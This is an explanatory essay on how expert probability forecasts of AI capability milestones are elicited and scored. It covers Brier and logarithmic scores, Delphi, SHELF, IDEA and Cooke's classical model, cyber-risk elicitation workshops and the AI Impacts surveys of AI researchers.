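# Expert probability estimates of AI capability milestones: how they are elicited and how they can be checked

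## What a probability forecast says and how it is scored

Researchers, survey panels and commentators often estimate the percentage chance that artificial intelligence (AI) will reach some capability, such as outperforming people at every task, by a given date. This percentage is a probability forecast, and a milestone is a stated capability that AI systems either have or have not reached by the date. People collect these forecasts through interviews, mass surveys, expert panels and online tournaments. Once the date has passed, anyone can compare a forecast with what happened, but only if the forecast was specific enough.

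Two invented statements about household robots show the difference between a vague prediction and a forecast that can be scored. A columnist writes that robots will very probably be washing our dishes before long. A roboticist named Okafor writes, on 1 October 2026, that she gives a 70% probability to a robot under AI control clearing, washing and putting away the dishes in at least 18 of 20 homes new to it, without human help, by 31 December 2029. She says that this should be judged by the published results of a standards institute's annual trial, and that she got her figure by extending the trend in pass rates from the last four trials.

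No event could prove the columnist wrong, because "before long" has no deadline, "very probably" could mean 60% or 95%, and some readers would accept a single demonstration kitchen while others would require a product in the shops. But any reader can score Okafor's statement in early 2030.

### What a checkable forecast states

Her statement has six parts, and a forecast that lacks any of them is hard or impossible to check.

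1. The event, in terms that leave little to argue about later. Okafor gives a number of homes and rules out human help.
2. The deadline. Without one, a forecast can come true but can never fail.
3. The judge or data source that settles the matter, here the institute's published results. Event, deadline and judge together make up the resolution criteria: the written rule, fixed in advance, for what outcome counts, by when, and who or what decides.
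4. The probability, as a number.
5. The author and the method. A track record belongs to somebody, and the same 70% might be one person's hunch, the median of 500 survey answers or the output of a statistical model.
6. The date of the forecast. Seventy per cent three years ahead is a different achievement from 70% in the week of the trial, and an undated forecast is easy to replace quietly with a better one.

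Prediction tournaments, in which everybody answers the same list of questions, already use roughly this form. *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (2023) describes the standard question as a request for the probability of a specified event before a specified date. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) includes the instructions for a software agent that drafts such questions. The instructions also require that a good forecast lie between 5% and 95%, and that two good forecasters be able to differ by at least 20 percentage points. These requirements make the answers more useful to check, because a question that everybody answers with 99% does not separate good forecasters from bad ones.

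### Why one outcome cannot refute 70%

The 70% in Okafor's forecast is a degree of belief, meaning how strongly she expects the event given what she knows. It is not a measurable property of the robot, nor is it a frequency of success over many trials, since the 2029 deadline will pass only once. A 70% degree of belief means that she regards 70 pence as the fair price of a ticket that pays one pound if a robot passes and nothing otherwise. She would buy the ticket at 60 pence and sell it at 80.

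Two people with different information can hold different degrees of belief about an event without either having made a mistake. They can't look up the right probability afterwards, because they learn only whether the event happened. In *Who has the best probabilities?*, an introduction to scoring based on a football prediction contest at the University of York, MacKay (2025) writes that nobody knows the "true" probabilities or ever will.

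Suppose no robot passes by the deadline. Okafor gave that outcome a 30% chance, so it doesn't prove the forecast wrong. A single outcome can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%, but it can support one forecast over another. If a colleague had put the chance of success at 20%, and so the chance of failure at 80%, the failure would support the colleague's forecast over Okafor's by 80 to 30, or about 2.7 to 1. A success would have supported Okafor's by 70 to 20, or 3.5 to 1. Either result would be weak evidence, and the obvious remedy is to collect more outcomes.

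### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, and checking it requires many forecasts. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) gives the example that, among all the cases to which a forecaster gave a probability of about 80%, the event should have happened in about 80%. The usual check is to sort the forecasts into bins, such as 70% to 80%, count how often the event happened in each, and plot the observed frequency against the stated probability. For a calibrated forecaster, the points lie near the diagonal. A weakness of this method is that changing from nine bins to ten or eleven can drastically alter the plot.

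A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without indicating which milestones AI systems will reach. In an invented example, AI systems reach seven of ten milestones by the deadline. Forecaster A gave every milestone a 70% chance, so A's calibration is perfect, but the forecasts don't distinguish the seven from the other three. Forecaster B gave 90% to the seven that were reached and 20% to the other three. B has discrimination, the ability to tell events that happen from those that do not. Her calibration is a little worse than A's because she was underconfident: all of her 90% events happened and none of her 20% events did.

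A's performance is a special case, because a constant forecast equal to the overall frequency is the only kind that is calibrated but has no discrimination at all (*More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes*, 2021). Producing such a forecast still takes some knowledge. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, gave a weather forecaster credit for recognising that a whole period would be wetter than normal, even if he could not tell one day in it from another. But he warned that a good match between forecast and observed frequencies is not enough to show how useful the forecasts are, and that the most useful ones generally lie near the ends of the probability scale. Similarly, Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, say that forecasters should aim to make their predictions as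 sharp (narrow or extreme) as they can while staying calibrated.

### The Brier and logarithmic scores

A scoring rule combines a forecast and its outcome into one number. Write p for the stated probability, and let y be 1 if AI systems reach the milestone and 0 if they do not. The two common rules are:

Brier score = (p − y)²

Logarithmic score = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

Both scores are averages over all the questions, and lower is better. For each question, the logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Conventions vary, so published scores may not be directly comparable. Brier added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his original score runs from 0 to 2 and is twice the modern one. MacKay flips the sign of the logarithmic score so that higher is better.

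The error is squared because scoring by the plain distance between forecast and outcome would reward exaggeration. Someone who believes 70% and says 70% expects an average distance of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, but if she says 100%, she expects only 0.30. This problem concerned Brier, then at the US Weather Bureau, where forecasters could end up studying the scoring system instead of the weather. A scoring rule is proper if stating one's true probability gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if every other answer gives a worse one. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Brier with being the first to look for a rule that forecasters could not game by misstating their beliefs, and John McCarthy with the first clear statement of the general idea in 1956.

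Both scores pass the test. Let q be the probability the forecaster believes and p the probability she states. Her expected scores are as follows.

Brier: q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)², which is smallest when p = q.

Under the logarithmic rule, the expected penalty is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its slope with respect to p is (p − q) / [p(1 − p)], which is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above q, so the expected penalty is again lowest at p = q.

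A forecaster who reports a probability other than the one she believes worsens her expected Brier score by the square of the difference. If she believes 70%, her expected score is 0.21 if she reports 70%, 0.25 if she reports 90%, and 0.30 if she reports 100%.

A weaker scoring rule counts right and wrong calls, treating any forecast above 50% as a "yes". Dimitriadis and colleagues class this rule as proper but not strictly proper, because the score depends only on which side of 50% the forecast falls. A forecaster who says 51% and one who says 99% get the same score, so neither has a reason to choose the number carefully.

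Here are the ten milestones again, with two more forecasters. C says 50% to everything and D says 100% to everything.

| Forecaster | Stated probabilities | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% for all ten | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| B | 90% for the seven reached, 20% for the other three | 0.019 | 0.14 |
| C | 50% for all ten | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| D | 100% for all ten | 0.30 | infinite |

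A's Brier score is (7 × 0.3² + 3 × 0.7²) / 10 = 0.21, and B's is (7 × 0.1² + 3 × 0.2²) / 10 = 0.019. D was right seven times out of ten but still scores worse than C, whose forecasts gave effectively no information.

The two scores differ most over D, because D three times gave no chance at all to what then happened. Each of those forecasts adds one point to D's Brier score, but the logarithmic penalty is infinite and no later success can offset it. MacKay defends this harshness by comparing D to a gambler who stakes everything on the wrong outcome and can no longer play. Even when nobody claims certainty, the logarithmic score is more sensitive than the Brier score to errors near 0% or 100%. Suppose somebody says 5% when the true chance of an event is 1%, or 54% when it is 50%. Each error adds 0.0016 to the expected Brier score. The first adds 0.025 to the expected logarithmic penalty, nearly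 eight times as much as the second, which adds 0.003. The choice of rule therefore matters a good deal for milestones that most people think very unlikely.

Two large public forecasting sites use different scoring rules. Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score, according to Waghmare and Ziegel. They warn that two proper scoring rules can rank the same pair of imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. An organiser who chooses the rule after seeing the outcomes can therefore sometimes decide who wins.

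An average Brier score can be split into parts that show what went wrong. In the terms that Dimitriadis and colleagues use, it equals uncertainty plus miscalibration minus discrimination. Uncertainty depends only on the share of events that happened, f, and equals f(1 − f), which is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for all four forecasters. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between the stated probability in each bin and the frequency in that bin. Discrimination is the average squared gap between each bin's frequency and the overall frequency. A has zero miscalibration and zero discrimination, so A's score is exactly 0.21. B has the maximum discrimination of 0.21, which cancels the uncertainty, so her score of 0.019 is all miscalibration, caused by underconfidence. C and D have no discrimination, and miscalibration adds 0.04 and 0.09 to their scores. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*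 (2013) gives a simple benchmark, which only B meets: a useful set of forecasts should score below its own uncertainty term.

The uncertainty term also makes it unreliable to compare people who answered different questions. A forecaster who picks easy questions, where the event happens 95% of the time, can answer 95% every time and score 0.0475 with no discrimination, which looks much better than A's 0.21. Gneiting and Raftery therefore treat scores as directly comparable only when they refer to the same set of situations. Rescaling a score against a baseline forecast gives a skill score, but skill scores are generally not proper, and MacKay concludes that there is no fair way to compare scores from different tournaments. The problem disappears when everyone answers the same questions, because the uncertainty term is then the same for every forecaster and cancels when one score is subtracted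 from another.

Under the Brier score, a group's average forecast never scores worse than its members do on average, and it scores better whenever they disagree. If A and D average their forecasts to 85% for every milestone, the pooled forecast scores 0.2325, while their separate scores average 0.255. This improvement comes from arithmetic and doesn't depend on what the members know. A panel's good score therefore does not show that its typical member forecasts well.

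### How many resolved forecasts a track record needs

Ten questions are too few to test calibration well. Even if each of A's milestones had a true chance of exactly 70%, exactly seven would be reached only about 27% of the time, so a perfectly calibrated forecaster would usually look slightly off.

A standard calculation shows what it takes to do better. Say that a forecaster has given 80% to each of a series of events. We want to know whether such events really happen 80% of the time, or only 60%, which would be serious overconfidence. The test should wrongly accuse a calibrated forecaster at most 5% of the time, and it should catch the overconfident one 80% of the time (its power). The formula in NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a handbook page from the US standards agency about defect rates in factories, applies just as well to forecasts:

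N ≥ [(1.645 × √(0.8 × 0.2) + 0.842 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.8 − 0.6)]² ≈ 29

The figures 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to the 5% false alarm rate and the 80% detection rate. The test therefore needs about 30 resolved questions, or 34 with the correction the handbook recommends because events come in whole numbers. The correction matters because no cutoff meets both targets with 30 questions. A calibrated forecaster would expect 24 of the 30 events to happen. By exact calculation, flagging anyone with 19 or fewer gives a false alarm rate of 2.6% but catches only 71% of overconfident forecasters. Flagging anyone with 20 or fewer catches 82% but raises the false alarm rate to 6%.

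Thirty questions are enough only because a gap of 20 percentage points is large. Under the same conditions, telling 80% from 70% takes 109 questions, and telling 80% from 75% takes 419. The forecaster must have given about 80% to all of these questions, so someone who uses the whole scale needs a similar number at each level. The questions must also be independent of one another, which AI milestones are not. At three forecasts a year, it takes ten years to make 30, not counting any wait for the deadlines.

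The same noise affects the ranking of two forecasters. In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous (2019) compares a contestant who knows every true probability, and whose Brier scores add up to exactly 25.0, with a rival whose total is 26 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.98. Over 100 questions, being wrong by ten percentage points on every question adds one point to the expected total (100 × 0.1² = 1). Despite this substantial handicap, the rival has around a 15% chance of getting the better score. Because the error is squared, a ten-point mistake adds only 0.01 per question to the expected score, and luck in the outcomes can easily outweigh that.

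Luck also gives contestants a reason to misreport their probabilities. Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting honestly, but a good average may not be enough to win first prize. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) reports a simulation with 10,000 runs of a tournament of ten yes-or-no questions. Some of the skilled players reported honestly and others deliberately pushed their probabilities towards 0% or 100%. The honest players came last of the four groups compared, behind both kinds of exaggerator and unskilled players who got lucky. Exaggeration worsens a player's average score but makes the score more variable, and in a short contest first place tends to go to someone with an extreme score.

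MacKay did the opposite when he was ahead in his department's first football forecasting tournament with a few matches left. He switched to more cautious probabilities than he had calculated, to protect his lead over the head of department. He advises organisers to drop the winner-takes-all prize and to collect every forecast before the first match.

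## Structured elicitation: protocols that question and test experts

Structured elicitation is a way to get usable probabilities from experts before they have built a track record, which takes years. The organiser asks a small panel the same carefully worded questions, records the experts' reasons along with their numbers, and combines the answers by a rule fixed in advance. Nuclear safety engineers were early users because they had to estimate the chance of accidents that had hardly ever happened. Researchers have since applied these methods to volcanoes, food poisoning, melting ice sheets and, recently, AI-assisted cyberattacks.

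### Why not just ask for a number?

Experts often give ranges that are too narrow, which psychologists call overconfidence. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, analysed the answers of 530 experts on 49 panels, who had estimated quantities from their own fields that the organisers could check. About three quarters failed a calibration test that a calibrated expert should fail only one time in twenty. Some may have failed because their ranges were too wide or too far to one side, but in each case the stated probabilities poorly matched how often the expert was right.

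A second problem is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity experts how likely a criminal group was to succeed in creating malware with a language model's help. They told the experts that the chance without a model was 25%, then asked the question five times, each time about a more capable model. Some participants said afterwards that this order had inclined them to raise their estimate every time.

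Experts can also give different numbers because they interpret the question differently. Murray and colleagues told the experts the hardest test task that the model could solve. The experts wanted to know whether "solve" meant once or consistently, and how well defended the victim was. One expert's estimate for the weakest model fell from 75% before the discussion to 30% after it. The organisers later discarded the answers of two participants who had misunderstood the question. They would probably have missed these problems if they had only sent out a form and averaged the replies.

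The format of the answer can greatly affect estimates of very small probabilities. Karger and colleagues (2023) reported that showing people examples of rare events, and asking them to answer in the form "1 in X", lowered their probabilities of human extinction by nearly six orders of magnitude. A fall of six full orders would take 5% to 1 in 20 million. Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys of AI researchers, doubts this finding, and it is hard to interpret. Somebody who writes 1% because it feels like the smallest sensible answer may need the new format to give her real estimate. But the examples of one-in-a-million events also act as anchors, and could lower the answer of somebody who meant 5%. The experiment shows that at least one of the two formats badly distorts answers, but not which one.

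### Delphi, SHELF and IDEA

Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) describes the usual sequence. The experts read the same briefing material, and each independently writes down a probability and the reasons for it. A facilitator removes the names and circulates a summary of the agreements, the disagreements and the outliers' reasoning. The experts then revise their estimates, and the rounds continue until the estimates converge. Three rounds typically take three to four months.

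The rounds are meant to reduce disagreement. Anonymity removes one cause of false agreement, because nobody knows which estimate came from the most senior person in the group. But estimates can also converge because people drift towards the middle without learning anything, and the final figures look the same either way. Readers can judge how much the experts moved, and why, only if the organiser also publishes the first-round answers and the experts' reasons.

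The Sheffield framework (SHELF), developed by statisticians at the University of Sheffield, aims to produce a single probability distribution that the group can stand behind. The experts first review a dossier of evidence, and each privately states a plausible range, a median and usually the quartiles. The facilitator turns these into curves, shows them to everyone and asks the experts to explain the differences. The group then has to agree on what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the whole discussion. This lets experts keep their own opinions while accepting that an outsider would give the other arguments some weight. Finally, the facilitator fits a curve to the agreed figures and tells the group what it implies, in case they want to change something. Disagreement among the experts makes the final curve wider, at least if the facilitator is skilled and keeps the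 most talkative person from dominating.

IDEA takes its name from its four steps: investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate.

1. Investigate. Each expert studies the material alone and makes a private first estimate. For a quantity, the usual form has four questions: the lowest plausible value, the highest, the best guess, and how sure the expert is that the truth lies between the first two. Thinking about both extremes before settling on a best guess is a guard against overconfidence.
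2. Discuss. The facilitator shows the group all the estimates and directs the discussion to the points where they differ most.
3. Estimate. Each expert makes a second private estimate.
4. Aggregate. The organiser combines the second estimates mathematically.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which applies the protocol to AI, states that experts do not have to reach consensus or even change their first answers. The discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence. Any disagreement left after that is real and shows in the spread of the second estimates.

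None of these three procedures requires the organiser to check whether the experts are good at giving probabilities. An expert who sounds confident but is poorly calibrated counts as much as any other, and perhaps more in a discussion.

### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, built his classical model around such a check. Besides the organiser's main questions, every expert answers a set of seed questions from their own field, whose answers the organiser already has or will soon get.

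For each question, the expert gives the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of her probability distribution. In an invented example, the seed question for a panel of roboticists is how many minutes the fastest robot will need to clear a table in a trial that finishes next month. Expert E answers 4, 7 and 15, which means she gives a 5% chance to a time below 4 minutes, a 50% chance to a time below 7, and a 5% chance to a time above 15. Her three numbers divide the possible answers into four bands, with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.

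The calibration score compares these probabilities with how often the true values land in each band. Let N be the number of seeds, p the stated probability of a band and s the share of true values that fell in it. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, gives the test statistic as:

T = 2N × Σ s ln(s / p), summed over the four bands

Suppose E answers ten seed questions. Two true values fall below her 90% intervals, two fall above them, and three fall in each of the two inner bands. A calibrated expert would expect one value in ten to fall outside her intervals, but four of E's did.

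T = 2 × 10 × [2 × 0.2 × ln(0.2 / 0.05) + 2 × 0.3 × ln(0.3 / 0.45)] ≈ 6.2

E's calibration score is the probability that a calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by chance, so a higher score is better. Analysts get this p-value from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, and here it is about 0.10. If E kept the same proportions over twenty seed questions instead of ten, T would double to about 12.4 and her score would drop to about 0.006, making bad luck a much less plausible explanation.

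The score is rather lenient when an expert answers only a few questions. By direct calculation, four or more of ten true values would fall outside a calibrated expert's 90% intervals only about 1.3% of the time. Cooke's figure is so much higher partly because his statistical test measures any departure from the four expected frequencies, not specifically intervals that are too narrow.

Calibration alone would reward an expert who gave enormous ranges, so the model also has an information score. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest range that covers every expert's percentiles and the true value, and extends it by 10% at each end. An expert with no information would spread her probability evenly over this range. If r is the share of the range that a band takes up, the expert's information on that question is:

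Information = Σ p ln(p / r), summed over the four bands

The information score is the average over all the seeds. Suppose that the range runs from 0 to 100 on every question. E always puts her percentiles at 40, 50 and 60, so her two inner bands each take up a tenth of the range, and she scores 1.15. A more cautious colleague, F, uses 20, 50 and 80 and scores 0.23. (In a real panel the percentiles would move from question to question.)

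An expert's weight is proportional to her calibration score multiplied by her information score.

| | E | F |
|---|---|---|
| True values in the four bands, ten seeds | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 1, 4, 4, 1 |
| Calibration score | 0.10 | 0.83 |
| Information score | 1.15 | 0.23 |
| Product | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| Weight after ten seeds | 38% | 62% |
| Weight if the proportions hold over twenty seeds | 5% | 95% |

After ten seed questions, E still gets more than a third of the weight because her ranges are narrow, but after twenty, their narrowness hardly helps her. According to *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017), calibration scores usually determine the weights in practice too, because they commonly differ by several orders of magnitude within a panel, whereas even a twofold difference in information scores is noteworthy.

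The analyst usually sets a cutoff and gives no weight to experts whose calibration scores fall below it. The analyst scores the combined forecast on the seeds as if it were another expert, and picks the cutoff that gives it the best score. The combined forecast is the weighted average of the experts' distributions. Averaging their percentiles instead can give badly wrong results. In an example from Cooke and colleagues, one expert's 90% interval runs from 0 to 1 and another's from 10 to 11. Averaging the end points gives an interval from 5 to 6, which is just as narrow but covers values that both experts consider very unlikely.

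The classical model doesn't require experts to agree. Their answers to the seed questions determine whose distribution dominates. In about a third of the 33 panels that Colson and Cooke examined, one expert received all the weight.

Using a p-value as a weight is odd, because a perfectly calibrated expert's calibration score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Two perfectly calibrated and equally informative experts might score 0.2 and 0.8 by luck, and the second would get four times the weight of the first. The cutoff has the same weakness, since it also depends on the exact scores.

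In *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, Clemen (2008) questioned whether the scheme gives experts a positive incentive to report their beliefs truthfully on each variable. The calibration score on its own is not a proper scoring rule. Colson and Cooke reply that the product of the two scores, used with a cutoff, is strictly proper in the long run, over a large set of questions. They also object to scoring each question separately, with something like the Brier score, and adding up the results. An expert who gives heads a 50% chance on every toss of an unfamiliar coin gets the same total from 50 heads in 100 tosses as from 100 heads, although her forecast was excellent in the first case and terrible in the second. This is true, but it matters less when several experts answer the same questions. After 100 heads, a colleague who had said 90% would have an average Brier score of 0.01 per toss,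 against her 0.25.

### Performance weights against equal weights

This work is worthwhile only if the performance-weighted forecast beats one that weights all experts equally. Colson and Cooke scored both on the seed questions used to set the weights, and performance weights did better in 32 of 33 panels. That is weak evidence, because the weights were fitted to the answers to those questions. Clemen asked how the method performs on other questions, and Cooke (2008) replied that this was the most important issue Clemen had raised.

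Waiting for the answers to the questions of real interest would be the best test, but this is seldom possible because organisers consult experts when nobody can observe the answers. Researchers have therefore split the seeds, using some to set the weights and the rest to test them. Colson and Cooke review the early attempts, including two by Lin and Cheng and a much larger one by Eggstaff and colleagues.

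| Test | Panels | How the seeds were split | Result for performance weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clemen | 14 | one seed left out at a time | better in 9, not significant |
| Lin and Cheng, 2008 | 28 | one seed left out at a time | significantly better |
| Lin and Cheng, 2009 | 40 | one seed left out at a time | no significant difference |
| Cooke, 2008 | 13 with at least 16 seeds | two halves, each predicting the other | better in 20 of 26 comparisons |
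| Eggstaff and colleagues, 2014 | 62 | every possible split | better in 45 |
| Colson and Cooke | 33 | 80% to set weights, 20% to test | better in 26 |
| Cooke and colleagues | 49 | 80% to set weights, 20% to test | better in 42 |

If the two kinds of weight were equally good, the chance of a result as strong as 26 out of 33 would be 0.001, and for 42 out of 49 it would be about 2 in 10 million. The 49 panels include the earlier 33, so the two results are not independent. Cooke, who invented the method, is an author of both papers.

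The mixed results come from leaving out one seed at a time, and Cooke argues that this procedure is biased against his method. His example uses two experts who predict coin tosses. One gives heads an 80% chance and the other 20%, and the coin lands heads and tails equally often. If the experts are weighted by how probable their forecasts made the results, they get equal weights and a combined forecast of 50%. But if one tail is left out, the expert who favours heads has done better on the remaining tosses, so she gets four times her colleague's weight and the combined probability of tails falls to 32%. The test then compares this forecast with the missing tail. Leaving out a head lowers the probability of heads in the same way. Over ten tosses, these forecasts make the results nearly 90 times less probable than the 50% forecast would. The argument is sound, and it is a good reason to trust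 the larger splits more.

The larger splits leave few seeds for testing. With ten seeds, an 80% split sets the weights on eight and tests them on only two. The weights can also vary greatly from one split to another. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seeds, eight experts received some weight in at least one of the 560 possible splits, and for seven of those eight the weight ranged from 0 to 1. Cooke and colleagues accept that the test therefore supports the general method, but not the particular weights it produces for any one panel.

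It also matters what "better" means in the table. The two most recent tests compare the product of calibration and information. On calibration alone, equal weights did slightly better in the 49 panels, with an average score of 0.54 on the held-out seeds against 0.43 for performance weights. The advantage of performance weights comes from narrower ranges. Somebody who mainly wants to avoid overconfidence could reasonably choose equal weights and skip the seeds, while somebody who finds the equal-weight range too wide to act on has a reason to pay for them. One result doesn't depend on Cooke's own scores. In the data of Eggstaff and colleagues, the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth than the equal-weight median in 74% of 75 million held-out predictions. (That number sounds more impressive than it is, because they all come from the same 62 studies.)

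Cooke and colleagues also tested the method's assumption that some experts are consistently better than others. They randomly shuffled the answers to each question among a panel's members, a thousand times per panel. If differences between experts were noise, the real panels would look like the shuffled ones. But the average calibration score of the real panel was above the 95th percentile of its shuffled versions in 20 of the 49 studies, when chance would produce two or three. This fits a panel with a few good experts and many poor ones, because shuffling mixes bad answers into everyone's record. They estimate that the differences may be noise in roughly a fifth of panels. *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data* (Nane and Cooke, 2024) found in 6,761 expert forecasts that differences between questions accounted for more of the variation than differences between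 experts.

A newer criticism is that the chi-squared test assumes the seeds are independent, but organisers often choose the same indicator in several regions or years. If something unexpected moves that indicator everywhere, the true values all land in the same band, and even a perfectly calibrated expert gets a very low score. In Calleo's simulations, the standard score rejected up to 68% of calibrated experts at a level that should reject 5%. He estimates that in three social science studies, 18 to 21 seeds carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. The simplest version of his correction replaces the number of seeds with this smaller effective number. If E's twenty seeds were equivalent to only ten independent ones, her score would rise from 0.006 back to 0.10.

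### From AI test results to probabilities

Most uses of these protocols in AI concern what systems could help people do. In early 2025, for example, Murray and colleagues ran a workshop using Cybench, a set of 40 computer security puzzles. Cybench measures each puzzle's difficulty by the time the fastest human team needed to solve it. The organisers chose five puzzles, which had taken the fastest teams between 7 minutes and five and a half hours. For each one, the experts gave the probability that criminals would succeed in creating malware if that was the hardest puzzle their language model could solve. Following IDEA, the experts had seven and a half minutes for a first estimate, five for discussion and two and a half for a second estimate.

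Seven experts completed the exercise. They put the chance of success at 30% to 35% with the models of the time, up from the 25% baseline, and at 40% to 65% with a model that could solve everything in Cybench. The wide second range hides a split between the two discussion groups. For the fourth puzzle, the final estimates were 55%, 60% and 60% in one group and 33% and 33% in the other, although both groups had seen the same evidence. The group with the higher estimates thought that many criminal gangs lack technical skill, so a model that solves hard puzzles would help them a lot. The other group thought that real operations are messy in ways that isolated puzzles are not, and that few gangs know how to use a model well. With so few people, dividing them into groups differently might have changed the result. The experts' reasons are more useful than their average estimate because they show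 what somebody would have to measure to settle the disagreement.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, extended the approach to whole attacks. Nine cybersecurity experts made two rounds of estimates for one scenario, with a discussion in between. They estimated how many attackers there would be, how often each would try, how likely an attempt was to succeed and how much damage it would do, given a model's results on Cybench and a second benchmark, BountyBench. The experts' estimates varied much more for the open-ended quantities than for the probabilities, which cannot go above 100%, and varied more as the benchmark tasks got harder. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

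The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) asked computer scientists whether AI could answer the questions in its tests of adult skills, such as reading and arithmetic. Because these judgements are about existing systems, anyone with access to the questions can check them by giving the test to a system. The malware estimates are much harder to check because they describe a success rate under assumed conditions, and one successful or failed attack would be consistent with almost any of them.

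Lorenz and Fritz tried to get around this problem by testing their panel on similar questions that do have answers. Their panellists were language models, each told to play a different kind of expert. The researchers hid one AI agent's success rate on a security benchmark, showed the panel the other agents' results and asked it to estimate the missing figure. The two strongest models were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, while guessing the mean of the other agents gave errors of 12 to 20 points. But the ranges that the panellists called plausible contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, so Lorenz and Fritz seem right to say that readers should not treat them as calibrated intervals.

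This is close to a seed test, although the researchers did not use the results to give better panellists more weight. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applies Cooke's weights to language models, but the models answer exam questions rather than forecast AI capabilities. Increasing the number of seeds per subject from five to fifty raised the accuracy of the weighted answers from 85.9% to 87.4%. The description of the Cybench workshop, which used human experts, mentions no seed questions. It is unclear whether any study of AI capabilities has tested its human panel on seeds.

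### What good seed questions about AI would be

The seed questions would have to come from AI research. Cooke, Mendel and Thijs compared different kinds of seed question in 1988 and found that experts' results on almanac questions did not predict their results in their own field. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) also recommends questions about the future over questions about the past. This is especially important in AI, because an expert may remember a benchmark result from last month, and her answer about a result from two years ago is weak evidence of whether she understands current systems.

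The most promising seed questions are therefore about numbers that will be published within a few weeks. An organiser could ask experts to predict the score of a company's next model on a named test, run by a named evaluator with stated settings. Or an evaluator could share results in confidence before publishing them, so that the organiser can score the panel the same day. The experts should give percentiles for a score or a date, not just a yes or no, because percentiles contain more information.

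Lorenz and Fritz's hidden scores would also work with human experts, but an organiser should hide the newest and strongest systems. Lorenz and Fritz hid each agent in turn, so most of the questions only required estimating a score between known scores. On CyberGym, one of their three benchmarks, the panel's largest errors came where the hidden agent was better than every agent it could see, and forecasters of AI progress are always in that position.

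Independence would be the hardest requirement to meet. If twenty seeds are all about benchmark scores in the same month, one unexpectedly strong model could put most of the true values in the top band and make the whole panel look overconfident. Adding more questions of the same kind wouldn't solve this, because Calleo shows that if every pair of seeds has a correlation of at least 0.25, any number of them are worth at most about 15 independent ones. It would help to include quantities that change for other reasons, such as prices, failure rates in real use, or the time people need to check an AI system's work.

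The seeds should also test the step on which the experts disagree. Predicting Cybench scores would not have shown which of the two workshop groups was right, because their dispute was about what such scores mean for real attacks. Better seeds would have been questions about the results of forthcoming experiments in which people attempt realistic attacks with and without a model. Finding such questions takes work, and Cooke and colleagues report that agreeing on the best set of seeds often takes longer than coming up with them. Even these seeds would be answered within months, so an expert who predicts them well has shown that she understands the field as it is now. That is a good reason to prefer her forecast for next year, but a much weaker reason to prefer her forecast for 2045.

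## Surveys of AI researchers

The two AI panels in the last section had seven and nine human members. A survey reaches thousands of people and takes each of them a few minutes, with no facilitator or discussion. The main series of such surveys is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024.

In an October 2023 survey, AI researchers saw a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2047. This is the survey's best-known result, but its 50% date for a nearly identical event was 2116, and a later analysis of the responses produced a date of 2073. All three dates come from the same survey, so they differ because of the questions and the statistical methods.

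### Who answered

For the first two surveys, Grace's team invited authors from NeurIPS and ICML, two large machine learning conferences. In 2023 they tried to reach everyone who had published the year before at any of six leading venues, five conferences and one journal. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that the team collected about 21,800 names, found 18,459 working email addresses and received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%.

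To test whether money would raise the response rate, the survey team offered $50 to one pilot group and nothing to another. The group offered money replied so much more often that the team then extended the offer to everybody. The invitation was deliberately vague, describing the topic only as "the future of AI progress", according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which Grace wrote to answer critics.

Each respondent answered only some of the questions. The survey covered 39 specific tasks, such as folding laundry, and each person saw four of them, so each task received about 250 estimates. The question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) received 1,714 usable answers, and the one about full automation of labour (FAOL) received 774. The most useful feature of the design is that it randomly assigned people to different versions of the same question, so any large difference between the groups'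 answers can be attributed to the wording.

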